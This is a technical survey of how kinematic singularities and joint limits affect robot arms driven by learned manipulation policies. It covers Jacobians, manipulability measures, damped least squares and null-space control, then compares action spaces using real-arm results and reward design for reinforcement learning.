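# Keeping learned robot manipulation policies safe near kinematic singularities and joint limits

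## What singularities and joint limits do to a robot arm

A robot arm, or manipulator, is a chain of rigid links with a motor at each joint and a tool or gripper, called the end-effector or hand, at the far end. Industrial arms have traditionally followed motions programmed in advance. A newer approach gives the arm a policy, which is a trained function that maps observations (camera images, joint readings, sometimes a written instruction) to robot actions. A policy can handle objects and scenes that nobody programmed, but most policies contain no explicit model of the arm's geometry.

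A robot arm's geometry restricts how it can move. In certain postures, called kinematic singularities, the hand cannot move in at least one direction, however fast the joints turn. In nearby postures, even a slow hand motion may need very large joint speeds. Each joint also has a limited range of travel. Classical controllers, which compute joint motions from equations, account for both problems explicitly. Whether a learned policy has any comparable protection depends on how the robot converts its actions into motor commands.

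### From joint speeds to hand speeds

The posture of an arm with n joints is a list of n numbers, q = (q1, …, qn), usually angles. The set of all such lists is joint space. The hand's pose, meaning its position and orientation, is a point in task space, which has six dimensions, three for position and three for orientation. Each q gives exactly one pose, which is easy to compute. Finding a q that produces a desired pose is called inverse kinematics (IK), and it may have several solutions or none.

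For velocities the relation is linear at any given posture:

v = J(q) q̇

The Jacobian J(q), a matrix that changes with the arm's posture q, maps the joint velocities q̇ to the hand velocity v. Haviland and Corke (2022), in *Manipulator Differential Kinematics*, explain each column of J as the hand velocity that one joint contributes. A controller inverts J to find the joint velocities for a desired hand velocity, q̇ = J⁻¹v. With more than six joints, J is no longer square, so the controller uses the pseudoinverse J⁺, which gives the smallest joint velocities that produce the desired hand velocity. A singularity is a posture where J loses rank and has no inverse.

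The problem therefore arises with task-space commands. According to a tutorial by Ilian Bonev for the robot maker Mecademic, a six-axis arm stops only at a joint limit or a collision when an operator moves it joint by joint. When the operator steers the hand along straight lines, the same arm will often stop in the middle of its workspace for no apparent reason.

A planar arm with two links, each 1 m long, shows what happens. Let q1 be the shoulder angle, held for the moment at zero, and q2 the bend of the elbow. The first row of J is then (−sin q2, −sin q2), the second is (1 + cos q2, cos q2), and the determinant is sin q2. The arm is singular when it is straight (q2 = 0) and when it folds back on itself (q2 = 180°). Now command the hand to move at 0.1 m/s along the first link, back towards the shoulder. Inverting J gives

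q̇1 = −0.1 cos q2 / sin q2 and q̇2 = 0.1 (1 + cos q2) / sin q2.

For the same slow hand motion, the joint speeds are 0 and 0.1 rad/s with the elbow at 90°, about −0.57 and 1.14 rad/s at 10°, and about −5.7 and 11.5 rad/s at 1°. *Task-Space Singularity Avoidance for Control Affine Systems Using Control Barrier Functions* (Forghani, Raval and colleagues, 2026) simulates this arm with a target at the edge of its reach and shows the same spikes in joint speed as the elbow straightens.

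For the seven-joint Franka Research 3, Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* caps hand speed at 3.0 m/s and the speed of joints 1 to 4 at 2.62 rad/s. A command to move the hand at 0.1 m/s, a thirtieth of its limit, would pass a check on hand speed alone, but near a straight elbow it can require more than four times the permitted joint speed.

### Measuring closeness to a singularity

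Suppose the joints take every possible velocity whose combined size is 1. The resulting hand velocities fill an ellipsoid, long in the directions where the hand moves easily and short where it moves with difficulty. The half-lengths of its axes are the singular values of J, written σ, and at a singularity at least one of them is zero. Yoshikawa, in *Research on Manipulability*, recounts how this picture led to the manipulability index, which he proposed in 1984 and set out in English in 1985:

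w = √det(J Jᵀ)

The index equals the product of the singular values, so it is proportional to the ellipsoid's volume and is zero at a singularity. For the two-link arm it is |sin q2|. Another common measure is the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest. For the two-link arm it is about 2.6 when q2 is 90°, 29 at 10° and 286 at 1°.

The manipulability index and the condition number are quick to compute, but neither measures the distance to the nearest singularity, although engineers often use them as if they did. The index is a product of singular values, so it can stay large while one of them is tiny. Marić, Limoyo and colleagues (2018) point out in *Manipulability Maximization Using Continuous-Time Gaussian Processes* that an ellipsoid with one very short axis may still have a large volume. The condition number compares the axes with each other and, as *A Riemannian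 Metric for Geometry-Aware Singularity Avoidance by Articulated Robots* (2021) notes, does not measure the ellipsoid's overall size. Even on the two-link arm, the best posture depends on the measure. The index peaks with the elbow at 90°, the smallest singular value peaks at 120°, and the condition number is lowest at about 132°.

The index also depends on the size of the arm. If both links shrink to 0.5 m, the index falls to a quarter of its value at every elbow angle, although the arm is no closer to being straight. The index depends on units too, because the upper three rows of a full Jacobian describe translation and the lower three describe rotation. On a six-joint arm, switching from metres to millimetres multiplies the index by a billion. *A Tutorial on Shape Servoing of Deformable Objects* (2026) notes that switching between radians and degrees can change the condition number along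 with the index. A threshold such as "stop when w falls below 0.05" is therefore meaningful only for a specified robot, tool and set of units.

Haviland and Corke recommend computing the index from the translational rows or the rotational rows alone. This avoids mixing units, but it misses postures in which the arm can translate its hand in every direction and rotate it in every direction, yet can't hold the hand's position while rotating it. Detecting those postures requires the full matrix. Cui, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Distance Fields for Heterogeneous Constraints in Robot Configuration Space*, keep the full matrix and multiply its rotational rows by a characteristic length, so that all entries share a unit. They then set a threshold on the smallest singular value, which corresponds to the worst direction, and compute the true distance, in radians, from the current joint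 positions to the nearest posture below that threshold. This distance is harder to compute than the index because it needs either a search or a trained approximation. In their tests, the approximation located the nearest bad posture with errors of 0.011 to 0.034 rad.

In the same work, Cui and colleagues simulated a UR5e, a common six-joint arm. Across the simulated joint range, its median condition number was 17.8 and its maximum was about 50,000.

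### Wrist, elbow and shoulder

In most six-axis industrial arms, three joints position the wrist and three more, whose axes meet at a point, orient the hand. The Mecademic tutorial describes the three singularities of this design.

The wrist singularity is the one users encounter most often. It occurs when the axes of joints 4 and 6 line up, usually with joint 5 at zero. Both joints then rotate the hand about the same axis, so the hand loses one direction of rotation, and turning the joints by equal amounts in opposite directions leaves it still. A straight path through this posture may require joints 4 and 6 to turn 90° in opposite directions while the hand pauses. The posture can occur almost anywhere in the workspace, which is why operators often can't see what caused a stop.

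The elbow singularity occurs when the arm is straight, as in the two-link example. It lies at the edge of the arm's reach and is the easiest to foresee. The shoulder singularity occurs when the centre of the wrist lies above or below the first joint, on that joint's axis (or, on some designs, in a plane through it). The hand then cannot move sideways, along the axis of joint 2, and a path through this posture may need a half turn of joint 1. This singularity is harder to spot from joint readings because no single joint angle identifies it. Collaborative arms such as the UR3 have a different wrist, with parallel axes at joints 2, 3 and 4, and their own versions of the same three singularities.

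Definitions of a singularity in the safety literature can be narrower than the mathematical one. Robohub's *3 types of robot singularities and how to avoid them* (2016) quotes the American national standard for industrial robots, which defines singularities in terms of "the collinear alignment of two or more robot axes". This describes the wrist well but doesn't fit a straight elbow, where the axes are parallel and lie in one plane, though no two need coincide.

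A seventh joint makes singularities easier to avoid but does not eliminate them. A seven-joint arm can usually swing its elbow while its hand stays fixed, so it has a continuous family of postures for one hand pose and can often choose one far from a singularity. Müller (2024), in *Analytically Informed Inverse Kinematics Solution at Singularities*, analyses the seven-joint KUKA iiwa in its upright, fully stretched posture and finds that the Jacobian has rank 3 instead of the usual 6. Near that posture, the rank stays below 6 whenever joint 4 is at zero, whatever the angles of the other six joints. The Franka Research 3 reaches full extension with joint 4 at −0.467 rad, and the joint's permitted range ends at −0.117 rad. The elbow singularity at full extension is inside that range, so a policy can reach it without violating any position limit.

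Singularities also separate the different ways of reaching one pose. A typical six-axis arm can reach a pose in up to eight ways, by combining elbow up or down, shoulder forward or back, and wrist flipped or not. On the two-link arm, elbow up means q2 > 0 and elbow down means q2 < 0, and the arm has to straighten or fold completely to move continuously from one to the other. *A review of cuspidal serial and parallel manipulators* (Wenger and Chablat, 2022) explains that the same holds for most industrial designs, where two IK solutions merge at the singularity and the arm changes from one to the other there. An arm that starts a task elbow-up and needs to finish elbow-down may therefore have to cross a singularity, which is not a problem for a joint-space motion but is awkward when the hand has to move in a straight line.

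Some arms, called cuspidal, can move between IK solutions without meeting a singularity. Elias and Wen (2025) show in *Path Planning and Optimization for Cuspidal 6R Manipulators* that the ABB GoFa, a collaborative robot, is one. The FANUC CRX-10iA/L and the Kinova Link 6 are also cuspidal. This freedom can cause trouble when an arm repeats a path. In one of Elias and Wen's examples, the arm completes a closed welding path but ends in a different posture from the one it started in, and on the second round it gets stuck at a singularity. One successful run on a cuspidal arm is therefore weak evidence that the next will succeed. Manufacturers' tools can also miss some of the solutions. The GoFa has up to 16 IK solutions for a pose, but ABB's simulator returns at most eight.

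### Limits on position, speed, acceleration and torque

Strictly, a joint limit is a bound on position, the angle beyond which a joint cannot move. Motors and gears also limit speed, acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and torque. An arm can stay within any one of these limits and still exceed another.

The bounds on position and speed interact through braking distance. Joints 1 to 4 of the Franka Research 3 may turn at 2.62 rad/s and accelerate or brake at 10 rad/s². At full speed, a stop takes about 0.34 rad, or 20°, of travel, so a check that reacts only at the position limit reacts too late. Franka Robotics deals with this by lowering the permitted speed as a joint approaches its stop:

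q̇max(q) = √(2 a (qmax − q)) − b

with a and b fixed for each joint, and with the result kept between zero and the normal maximum. For joint 1 the reduction begins about 0.9 rad before the limit. At 0.1 rad the joint may still move towards the stop at 0.44 rad/s, and from 0.036 rad it may not move towards it at all. Motion away from the stop is free of this restriction. If a real-time command breaks one of the listed conditions, the robot aborts the motion.

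Near a singularity, a joint is likely to exceed its acceleration limit before its speed limit. Suppose the two-link arm had the Franka's limits and its hand moved outward, towards full stretch, at a steady 0.1 m/s. The elbow would exceed its acceleration limit of 10 rad/s² once its bend fell to about 9°, when its speed was still only 1.3 rad/s. It would not exceed its speed limit of 2.62 rad/s until the bend fell to about 4°, so a monitor that checked only speed would miss the problem until then.

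Unlike joint velocities, joint torques stay moderate at a singularity, because the torques that balance a force F at the hand are JᵀF, which involves no inverse. A straight arm, for example, can support a load along its length with almost no motor torque. Whether a motor reaches its torque limit depends on payload and posture. Cui and colleagues calculate that a UR5e, rated by its maker for 5 kg, can hold about 12 kg at rest in every posture they considered before a motor saturates. The rating is lower because motion and disturbances also need torque. A posture can therefore be far from every singularity and position limit and still leave too little torque for the next movement.

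### Damped least squares

The classical remedy for the speed spike dates from 1986, when Charles Wampler and, separately, Yoshihiko Nakamura and Hideo Hanafusa published it. Instead of demanding the exact hand velocity v, the controller accepts some error in return for slower joints. It chooses q̇ to minimise

‖J q̇ − v‖² + λ²‖q̇‖²

where the damping factor λ sets the price of joint speed. Setting the derivative with respect to q̇ to zero gives (JᵀJ + λ²I) q̇ = Jᵀv, where I is the identity matrix. Since JᵀJ + λ²I is always invertible when λ > 0, there is always a solution, and an equivalent way of writing it is

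q̇ = Jᵀ(J Jᵀ + λ²I)⁻¹ v.

An exact inverse multiplies the part of v along each axis of the ellipsoid by 1/σ, where σ is the singular value for that axis, and this factor grows without bound as σ shrinks. The damped inverse multiplies it by σ/(σ² + λ²), which is close to 1/σ when σ is much larger than λ, never exceeds 1/(2λ), and falls to zero at the singularity. The hand then achieves a fraction σ²/(σ² + λ²) of the wanted velocity along that axis, which is nearly all of it when σ is much larger than λ, half when they are equal, and almost none when σ is much smaller.

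With λ = 0.1, the two-link arm and the same command of 0.1 m/s give these results.

| Elbow angle | Smallest singular value | Joint speeds (rad/s) | Hand speed achieved towards the shoulder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.62 | 0.001 and 0.098 | 99 mm/s |
| 10° | 0.078 | −0.21 and 0.43 | 38 mm/s |
| 1° | 0.0078 | −0.034 and 0.070 | 0.6 mm/s |

At 1°, damping cuts the joint speeds from 11.5 rad/s to less than 0.1 rad/s. But the hand then moves at only 0.6 mm/s in the wanted direction, instead of 100 mm/s, and drifts sideways at about 1.0 mm/s. Both the speed spike and the stall are failures, and a method that prevents one often causes the other.

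How long a stall lasts depends on the direction of the command. An inward command at 1° bends the elbow a little, which improves the conditioning, and the arm reaches 10° in less than a second. An outward command straightens the elbow ever more slowly. If the arm is exactly straight, an inward command produces no joint motion for any value of λ. The arm could physically fold, but the first instant of folding moves the hand sideways or not at all, and a method built on J accounts only for that instant. Müller demonstrates this lock-up numerically on the KUKA iiwa. Starting from the stretched posture, with a target 1 cm away in each of two blocked directions, damped least squares made no progress in 15 iterations. Moving joints 2, 4 and 6 by 0.001 rad was enough to end the lock-up.

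Choosing λ is a compromise, and no value is correct. A constant λ reduces accuracy everywhere, even where the arm is well conditioned. *Singularity Avoidance in Inverse Kinematics* (Rudrasamudram and Malaichamee, 2026) describes a common refinement that raises λ only when the manipulability index drops below a threshold. This preserves accuracy in the open workspace, but the index depends on units and scale, so an engineer has to retune the threshold for each robot.

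### Null-space motion and joint-limit repulsion

An arm with more joints than its task requires has another option: it can change posture without moving the hand. The set of joint velocities that leave the hand still is the null space of J, and a controller can use it by adding a term to the pseudoinverse solution:

q̇ = J⁺v + (I − J⁺J) z

The vector z is a joint velocity the designer chooses to serve a secondary aim. The matrix in front of it removes every part of z that would move the hand. Lecture slides by van de Panne list the usual aims as avoiding obstacles, joint limits and singularities. To avoid singularities, z points in the direction that increases the manipulability index fastest. To avoid joint limits, it pushes each joint back towards the middle of its range, typically by descending the gradient of a function such as the sum of squared distances from the mid-range, each divided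 by the joint's total travel. The warehouse robot in *Design and Development of an automated Robotic Pick & Stow System* (2017) used null-space optimisation in this way to keep its IK solutions inside the joint limits.

Repulsion of this kind does not guarantee that a joint stays within its limits. The hand command has priority, so if the commanded motion drives a joint into its stop, the projection cancels any part of the push that would have prevented it. A six-joint arm that must control all six dimensions of its hand has no null space away from singularities, so the repulsion term is zero there. Several secondary aims can also compete for the same spare joint. Rudrasamudram and Malaichamee see a structural weakness in the classical methods, which express safety as a penalty that other terms can outweigh rather than as a constraint. Later controllers write the limits as hard constraints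 in an optimisation at every time step, and barrier functions extend this by limiting how fast the arm may approach a boundary.

### How training produces a policy

Reinforcement learning and imitation learning produce the policies that now command such arms. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, usually in simulation at first, a reward function scores the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the expected total reward over many trials. In imitation learning, a person demonstrates the task, often by steering the arm remotely, while software records the observations and actions. Training then adjusts the parameters until the policy's actions match the recorded ones. Neither method accounts for the Jacobian or the joint limits unless a designer includes them through the reward, the demonstrations, the choice of action space or the underlying controller. If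 the reward has no term for joint speed, training doesn't penalize spikes in speed, and if no demonstration came near a straight elbow, the policy has no example of how to behave there. Few researchers have measured the consequences directly. None of the reinforcement-learning papers on inverse kinematics that Rudrasamudram and Malaichamee reviewed reported how performance changed as the arm approached a singularity.

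## How learned policies run into these configurations

Policies that command the hand depend on an IK solver or an inverse Jacobian, which exposes them to singularities. Policies that command the joints directly don't need that conversion, but they can still run into joint limits. The type of command therefore determines which failures can occur: a speed spike, a stall, a jump between IK solutions or a collision with a joint stop.

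### From the policy's output to the motors

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Many output these actions as small changes in hand pose. The policy in *StairVLA* (2026) is typical and outputs three numbers for translation, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The controller computes the new hand pose, an IK solver finds joint positions that match it, and the motors track those positions.

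If the policy outputs a 2 cm move towards the shoulder for the two-link arm from the previous section, the arm has one 40 ms control step to complete it. With the elbow at 90°, the elbow bends another 1.6°, at an average of 0.7 rad/s. If the arm starts straight, the same move takes a 16° bend at an average of 7.1 rad/s, nearly three times the Franka Research 3's limit. The solver may return either an elbow-up or an elbow-down bend. A 2 cm move outwards from the straight arm has no solution, so the controller has to hold or stop.

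Deployed systems deal with this differently. In *More Than Picturing the Future* (2026), the solver respects joint limits, the arm holds its position when no feasible solution exists, and repeated failures end the run. *Imagine the Future, Internalize the Gist* (2026) uses damped least squares on a UR3 arm and caps joint speed at 2.5 rad/s. The arm executes ten actions at 5 Hz before the policy receives new images, so motion lost to the damping or the cap can go uncorrected for two seconds. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) leaves IK to the robot that runs the policy, so an output that is harmless on one arm may bring another close to a singularity.

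Absolute hand poses go through the same solver, but the target isn't defined relative to the arm's current pose. *GAE* (2025) reports that even small errors in predicted poses can lead to infeasible joint solutions or unstable motion. The system in *FeasibleCap* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks the motion of a handheld gripper against a robot model, starting each IK search from the previous frame's solution. The paper reports that when a demonstrator began a throw with an exaggerated swing, the solver could settle on a distant solution, making the computed joint positions jump.

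Controllers convert hand velocities into joint commands in several ways. *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning* (Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues, 2023) uses the pseudoinverse, with a null-space term that pulls the joints towards a default posture. *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues, 2026) solves IK for a target pose and divides the resulting joint change by the 40 ms step. That division multiplies any IK error by 25, so an error of 0.01 rad becomes an unwanted 0.25 rad/s. A third method, Cartesian impedance control, uses Jᵀ to compute joint torques that pull the hand towards its target like a spring. This avoids the spike in joint velocity, but at a singularity a pull in the blocked direction produces no torque, and the arm stalls. Aljalbout and colleagues avoided this controller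 because the commands of reinforcement-learning policies are too abrupt for it.

When a policy outputs joint actions, a singular posture causes no spike in joint speed because the joints turn at the commanded speed, though the hand still can't move in the lost direction. The remaining danger is the joint limits. A controller can scale joint-position targets to the permitted range, but a target at the far end of that range still causes a violent motion. Velocity commands and repeated increments can drive a joint into its stop unless something clips them. Torque commands offer the least protection because the policy itself has to brake the joint in time.

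| Policy output | Conversion to joint motion | Near a singularity | Near a joint limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-pose increment | IK from the current pose | Spike, stall or jump | No permitted solution, so the arm stalls |
| Absolute hand pose | IK on the target | The same, with larger jumps possible | The same |
| Hand velocity | Inverse Jacobian, or IK divided by step time | Spike without damping, stall with it | Joint runs towards its stop |
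| Joint position | None | No spike | Violent motion if the target is far away |
| Joint-position increment | Addition to the current reading | No spike | Increments add up until the joint reaches its stop |
| Joint velocity | None | No spike | Joint reaches its stop if the command persists |
| Torque | None | No spike | Joint can hit its stop at speed |

### Why training does not reveal the problem

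In imitation learning, the simplest loss is the mean squared difference between the policy's action π(o) for an observation o and the demonstrated action a:

L = E‖π(o) − a‖²

*Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains some policies with this loss and others with flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into an action by minimising a similar squared error. Neither formula contains the Jacobian. If a is a hand pose, a 1 mm error adds the same amount to the loss wherever the arm is. On the two-link arm, an inward error of 1 mm changes the elbow angle by 0.08° when the elbow is at 90° and by about 0.6° when it is at 10°. At 1°, an outward error of 1 mm puts the target out of reach.

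The way a policy encodes actions can make such errors worse. Most recent imitation policies predict a chunk of k future actions. In a step-wise encoding, each action is a change from the previous one, so the controller adds up the predictions and their errors. In a chunk-wise encoding, each action is a change from the pose at the start of the chunk. Feng and colleagues prove that step-wise addition can amplify the prediction error by about (2k + 1)/π, while the chunk-wise encoding leaves it unchanged. They also show that, to first order, this factor multiplies the amplification from converting to joint space, which for a pseudoinverse is at most 1/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of the Jacobian. For the two-link arm at 10°, σ is 0.078. With k = 30, a total error of 1 mm across the chunk could therefore become 0.25 rad in the joints with the step-wise encoding and 0.013 rad with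 the chunk-wise one. Both figures are worst cases, but a low training loss does not rule them out.

The demonstrations themselves may be infeasible for the robot. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *VISTA* that people who record motions with a handheld gripper are unaware of the target robot's joint limits. A policy that reproduces infeasible recordings perfectly has a low loss but outputs motions the robot can't perform.

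In reinforcement learning, the reward plays the same role as the loss. For picking up a block, Azimi and colleagues reward moving the block towards its target, bringing the gripper near it, avoiding the floor and completing the lift. For pushing, they reward moving the block and penalise distance from it and contact with the floor. Neither reward has a term for joint speed or conditioning.

Some policies also lack the information to recognise a bad posture. *StairVLA* and the policy in *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) receive the hand's pose and the gripper opening but no joint angles. Hand pose gives some information about posture, since the distance from shoulder to wrist determines the elbow's bend on many arms. But an arm may reach the same pose in several postures, which can differ in how close each joint is to its limit.

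Withholding joint readings from a policy improves generalisation but removes the most direct evidence of an approaching joint limit. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) removes both joint readings and hand pose, and reports that average success at untrained heights rose from 0% to 85%. A student's blog post, *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, describes a policy that relied on joint readings to continue whatever motion was under way. The robot jittered in place, with occasional violent jerks, even as validation loss kept falling. The student fixed this by hiding the joint readings during 60% of training at first, and less later.

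Simulation makes the problem even harder to see. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators rarely enforce limits on acceleration and jerk, whereas a real robot's controller often has a rate limiter that alters commands to stay within them. When they added the limiter to their simulation, learning "deteriorated massively". They attribute this to the limiter's output depending on earlier commands, which breaks the assumption that the current state and action determine what happens next. A policy trained without the limiter may therefore come to rely on motions that the real robot's controller will block or alter.

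### Reinforcement learning on a real arm

Aljalbout and colleagues compared 13 action spaces on two tasks, reaching a point and pushing a box. They trained more than 250 policies in simulation with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. For each action space and task, they tested the best three of five policies on a seven-joint Franka arm. They also measured how often a policy's commands violated the robot's motion limits.

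In simulated reaching, policies in every action space succeeded at least 89% of the time. On the real arm, reaching success ranged from 6% to 100%. Joint velocities did best overall, with 100% in reaching and 90% in pushing. Absolute joint positions did worst, with 6% and 4%, and violated a limit at every step. These policies involved no Jacobian, so moving to joint space does not by itself make a policy safe. Violation rates and success rates were not closely related. Joint-velocity policies violated limits in 66% of pushing steps but usually succeeded, because the real controller's filter and rate limiter removed the excess. One variant of joint-position increments violated limits in only 3% of steps but succeeded in only 36% of trials. Torque policies succeeded in 64% of reaching trials, but the team could not produce a torque policy for pushing that was safe to run.

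Azimi and colleagues extended the comparison to policies that receive camera images. The policies also received joint positions and velocities. They trained PPO policies in simulation for picking and pushing a small block, with ten random seeds for each of four interfaces. They then ran selected policies on a real Franka arm without further training, in 12 picking trials and 10 pushing trials per interface.

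In simulation, all four interfaces picked up the block in 98% to 100% of trials. On the real arm, both joint interfaces succeeded every time. Joint-position increments took a median of 2.1 seconds, against 3.6 for joint velocities, but they needed careful tuning of the controller's stiffness and produced about three times the jerk. Hand-pose increments succeeded in 5 of 12 trials, even after the team set a boundary to stop the arm from dragging the block towards its base. Hand velocities never succeeded, and the arm often drifted into unstable configurations or left the workspace.

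The table compares real-arm results from the two studies. For increments, it uses the variants that start from the arm's current reading. The last column gives the median distance the block moved.

| Interface | Reaching, Aljalbout and colleagues | Pushing, Aljalbout and colleagues | Picking, Azimi and colleagues | Pushing, Azimi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute hand pose | 25% | 57% | – | – |
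| Hand-pose increment | 44% | 55% | 41.67% | 0.050 m |
| Hand velocity | 43% | 73% | 0% | 0.000 m |
| Absolute joint position | 6% | 4% | – | – |
| Joint-position increment | 86% | 48% | 100% | 0.104 m |
| Joint velocity | 100% | 90% | 100% | 0.405 m |
| Torque | 64% | unsafe to run | – | – |

Joint velocities performed best in both studies. The evidence that joint interfaces generally beat hand interfaces is weaker, because hand velocities outperformed joint-position increments when Aljalbout and colleagues tested pushing.

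Neither study establishes that singularities caused the hand interfaces' failures. Some pushing runs with hand interfaces failed during training in simulation, and Azimi and colleagues suggest that singularities in the IK solution may have stalled the arm. For the real arm, they note that IK can produce abrupt joint motions near singularities, which idealised simulated motors can follow but real ones may not. They didn't isolate either effect.

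The result could have other explanations. Through IK, a small mismatch between the simulated and real link lengths also causes errors in the joint targets, whatever the arm's posture. The team also scaled down the hand commands for the real robot, by a factor of 2.5 for increments and 5 for velocities, while leaving joint-position increments almost unchanged. Scaling alone can't account for the result, since policies that commanded joint velocities succeeded despite a similar reduction. A straight elbow is an unlikely cause because the block was always well inside the arm's dexterous workspace, but wrist singularities can occur almost anywhere. Testing these explanations would require the arm's joint readings from the failed trials, or a repeat of the trials in postures known to be well conditioned.

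### Recording and imitating demonstrations

In imitation learning, the choice between hand and joint commands arises before training, when people record the demonstrations. An influential early example is ALOHA, a low-cost two-armed system that Zhao, Kumar and colleagues described in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023). An operator moves two small "leader" arms by hand, and two larger arms copy their joint angles. Zhao and colleagues chose this over tracking the operator's hand because fine manipulation often takes place near singularities, where standard IK "fails frequently", and their six-joint arms had no redundancy. They also found that the weight of the leader arm slowed the operator and damped small vibrations. They did not report how often IK failed.

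Copying joint angles lets the arm work near singularities, so the demonstrations will include those postures. A policy trained on the recorded joint positions can repeat them without IK. If an engineer converts the same recordings to hand poses, perhaps to use them on a different robot, a policy trained on those poses will again need IK near singularities.

Feng and colleagues ran the largest comparison of joint and hand actions for imitation learning, with more than 500 trained models and over 13,000 runs on real six-joint arms. They scored each run by how far the task had progressed. With chunk-wise increments, joint actions averaged 79.7 across the real robots and one simulated benchmark, against 78.4 for hand actions, when the policy used the simple squared-error loss, and 88.0 against 82.9 when it used flow matching. The choice between increments and absolute targets changed the score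 more, by 8 to 15 points.

The advantage of joint actions also depended on the amount of data. With the squared-error loss and 100 demonstrations per task, hand actions scored 75.6 and joint actions 69.7. With 500 demonstrations, joint actions were slightly ahead, at 91.3 to 90.0. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the mapping from images to joint angles, which is harder to learn and so needs more data. Hand actions did better when the team trained one policy for two different arms or adapted a large pretrained model, since a hand pose means the same thing on any robot. A developer who wants one policy for many robots therefore has a reason to choose hand actions, which depend on IK.

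The paper's appendices describe the pseudoinverse Jacobian in task-space control as "potentially ill-conditioned" but don't report how many IK failures occurred. These failures can't be identified from the scores either, because a run that touched the cup and then stalled at a singularity would get the same half mark as one in which the gripper slipped. The gap of 1 to 5 points between the interfaces therefore doesn't show how much singularities lowered the scores.

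### Commanding the spare joint

On a seven-joint arm, a hand pose leaves the elbow free to move, so the IK solver sets the elbow's position. *Redundancy-aware Action Spaces for Robot Learning* (Mazzaglia, Backshall et al., 2024) has the policy set it instead. The policy outputs a hand pose and one extra number for each spare joint. In one version, ERAngle, the extra number is the elbow's angle φ on the circle it can trace while the hand stays still. In the other, ERJoint, it is the angle of the base joint, and IK solves for the remaining six joints.

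With ERAngle, the policy often requested combinations of hand pose and elbow angle that the solver could not satisfy, especially early in training. Each failure stopped the arm and earned no reward, and the policy learned to make smaller moves. ERJoint was more reliable. In five tasks on a real Franka arm, with ten trials each, it succeeded in 80% to 100% of trials, close to the rate for full joint control. Ordinary hand-pose actions succeeded in 40% of trials on one task and never on the other four. Those failures are weak evidence about singularities because most tasks involved a confined or cluttered space, and the arm hit obstacles when its elbow was in the wrong place.

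Mazzaglia and colleagues state that singularities are rarer with ERJoint than with ordinary hand-pose actions but still occur. Once the policy has set the base joint, a controller has no spare motion left to move the arm out of a bad posture, so the policy would have to learn to do that itself. They also state that ERAngle does not have singularity problems, but this can't be true when the arm is fully stretched, because the elbow's circle shrinks to a point and φ has no effect. Azimi and colleagues used a similar arrangement in their hand interfaces, with the policy commanding the seventh joint separately, and those interfaces still transferred poorly.

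### How often policies enter these regions

No published study appears to measure how often deployed policies enter ill-conditioned regions. The closest figures concern recorded motions or offline checks.

*Phase-Conditioned Action Contracts for Auditable Microsurgical Control* (2026) replays a policy's hand commands on models of five arms and stops each replay at the first failure. The highest failure rate from joint limits or discontinuous joint motion on any arm was 4.14%. The replays are offline calculations for surgical motions, without dynamics or contact, and may pass close to a singularity without failing.

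Human demonstrations fare much worse. In *Human Demonstrations as Post-Training Data for Any Robot Body* (2026), 31.2% of the cases with a result passed a simulated feasibility check, even with a tolerance of 50 mm and 15°. Yin and colleagues found that, without feedback to the demonstrator, 83.1% of frames in a pick-and-place task violated at least one constraint on reach, joint speed or self-collision. Yet 8 of 10 such demonstrations completed the task when a real arm replayed them with capped hand speed, so the share of infeasible frames is evidently a poor guide to whether a motion will succeed. Yin and colleagues' software also computed the manipulability index for every frame, but they did not publish the values.

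Policies trained on feasible robot motions may do better. *Kinematics-Aware Diffusion Policy with Consistent 3D Observation and Action Space* (2025) tests a policy that predicts the positions of several points along the arm. Without a kinematic constraint, its predictions were on average 2.1 mm from positions the arm could take. This is reassuring about feasibility, but a feasible posture can still be singular.

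Researchers could make the missing measurement without new hardware. Robot controllers already read the joint angles, and from those and the arm's geometry an engineer can compute the Jacobian's smallest singular value and the distance to each joint limit at every step. Publishing these values alongside success rates would show whether failures cluster near singularities or joint limits.

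## Teaching the policy to stay away: rewards, constraints and demonstrations

If a policy was trained without regard to the arm's limits, the direct remedy is to include them in training, mainly because the policy can then act earlier than a run-time correction. A component that corrects actions at run time acts when the arm is already close to a limit, and by then it can often do little except slow or stop the arm. A policy shapes the whole motion, so it can avoid the need for correction by swinging the elbow out early or saving some wrist travel for a turn at the end.

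In *Bridging the gap between Learning-to-plan, Motion Primitives and Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kicki, Tateo and colleagues (2024) trained a seven-joint KUKA iiwa to strike an air hockey puck hard while keeping its mallet on the table. After the strike, the arm has to brake without lifting the mallet, possibly where its manipulability is low. The policy therefore plans the strike and the stop together, so a strike that leaves no room to brake counts against the plan.

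### Posture as part of the reward

In reinforcement learning, the simplest place to put the arm's limits is the reward. A typical combination is

r = r_task + w_m √det(J Jᵀ) − w_l Σᵢ max(0, |uᵢ| − 0.9)²

where uᵢ is the position of joint i, rescaled so that −1 and 1 are its two limits. The second term pays for manipulability at every step. The third is zero while every joint stays within the middle 90% of its range, and it grows as a joint nears its stop.

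The designer has to choose the weights w_m and w_l, which have no natural values. With w_l = 1, a joint pressed against its stop is penalised 0.01 per step. If that posture also brings the hand to a target that earns a reward of 1 per step, training will favour it despite the penalty.

Too large a weight on manipulability makes the policy neglect its task. Rana, Haviland and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots*, trained a policy to move a seven-joint Franka Panda arm to given points. The reward was 1 for each step with the hand at the goal and equal to the manipulability index for every other step. The learned policy's index averaged about 0.08 on the real arm, so a step at the goal gave roughly 12 times as much reward as a step elsewhere. If the index were multiplied by more than about 12, a step elsewhere would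 give more reward, and the best policy would hold a posture with a high index and never go to the goal. Computing the index in millimetres instead of metres would have the same effect.

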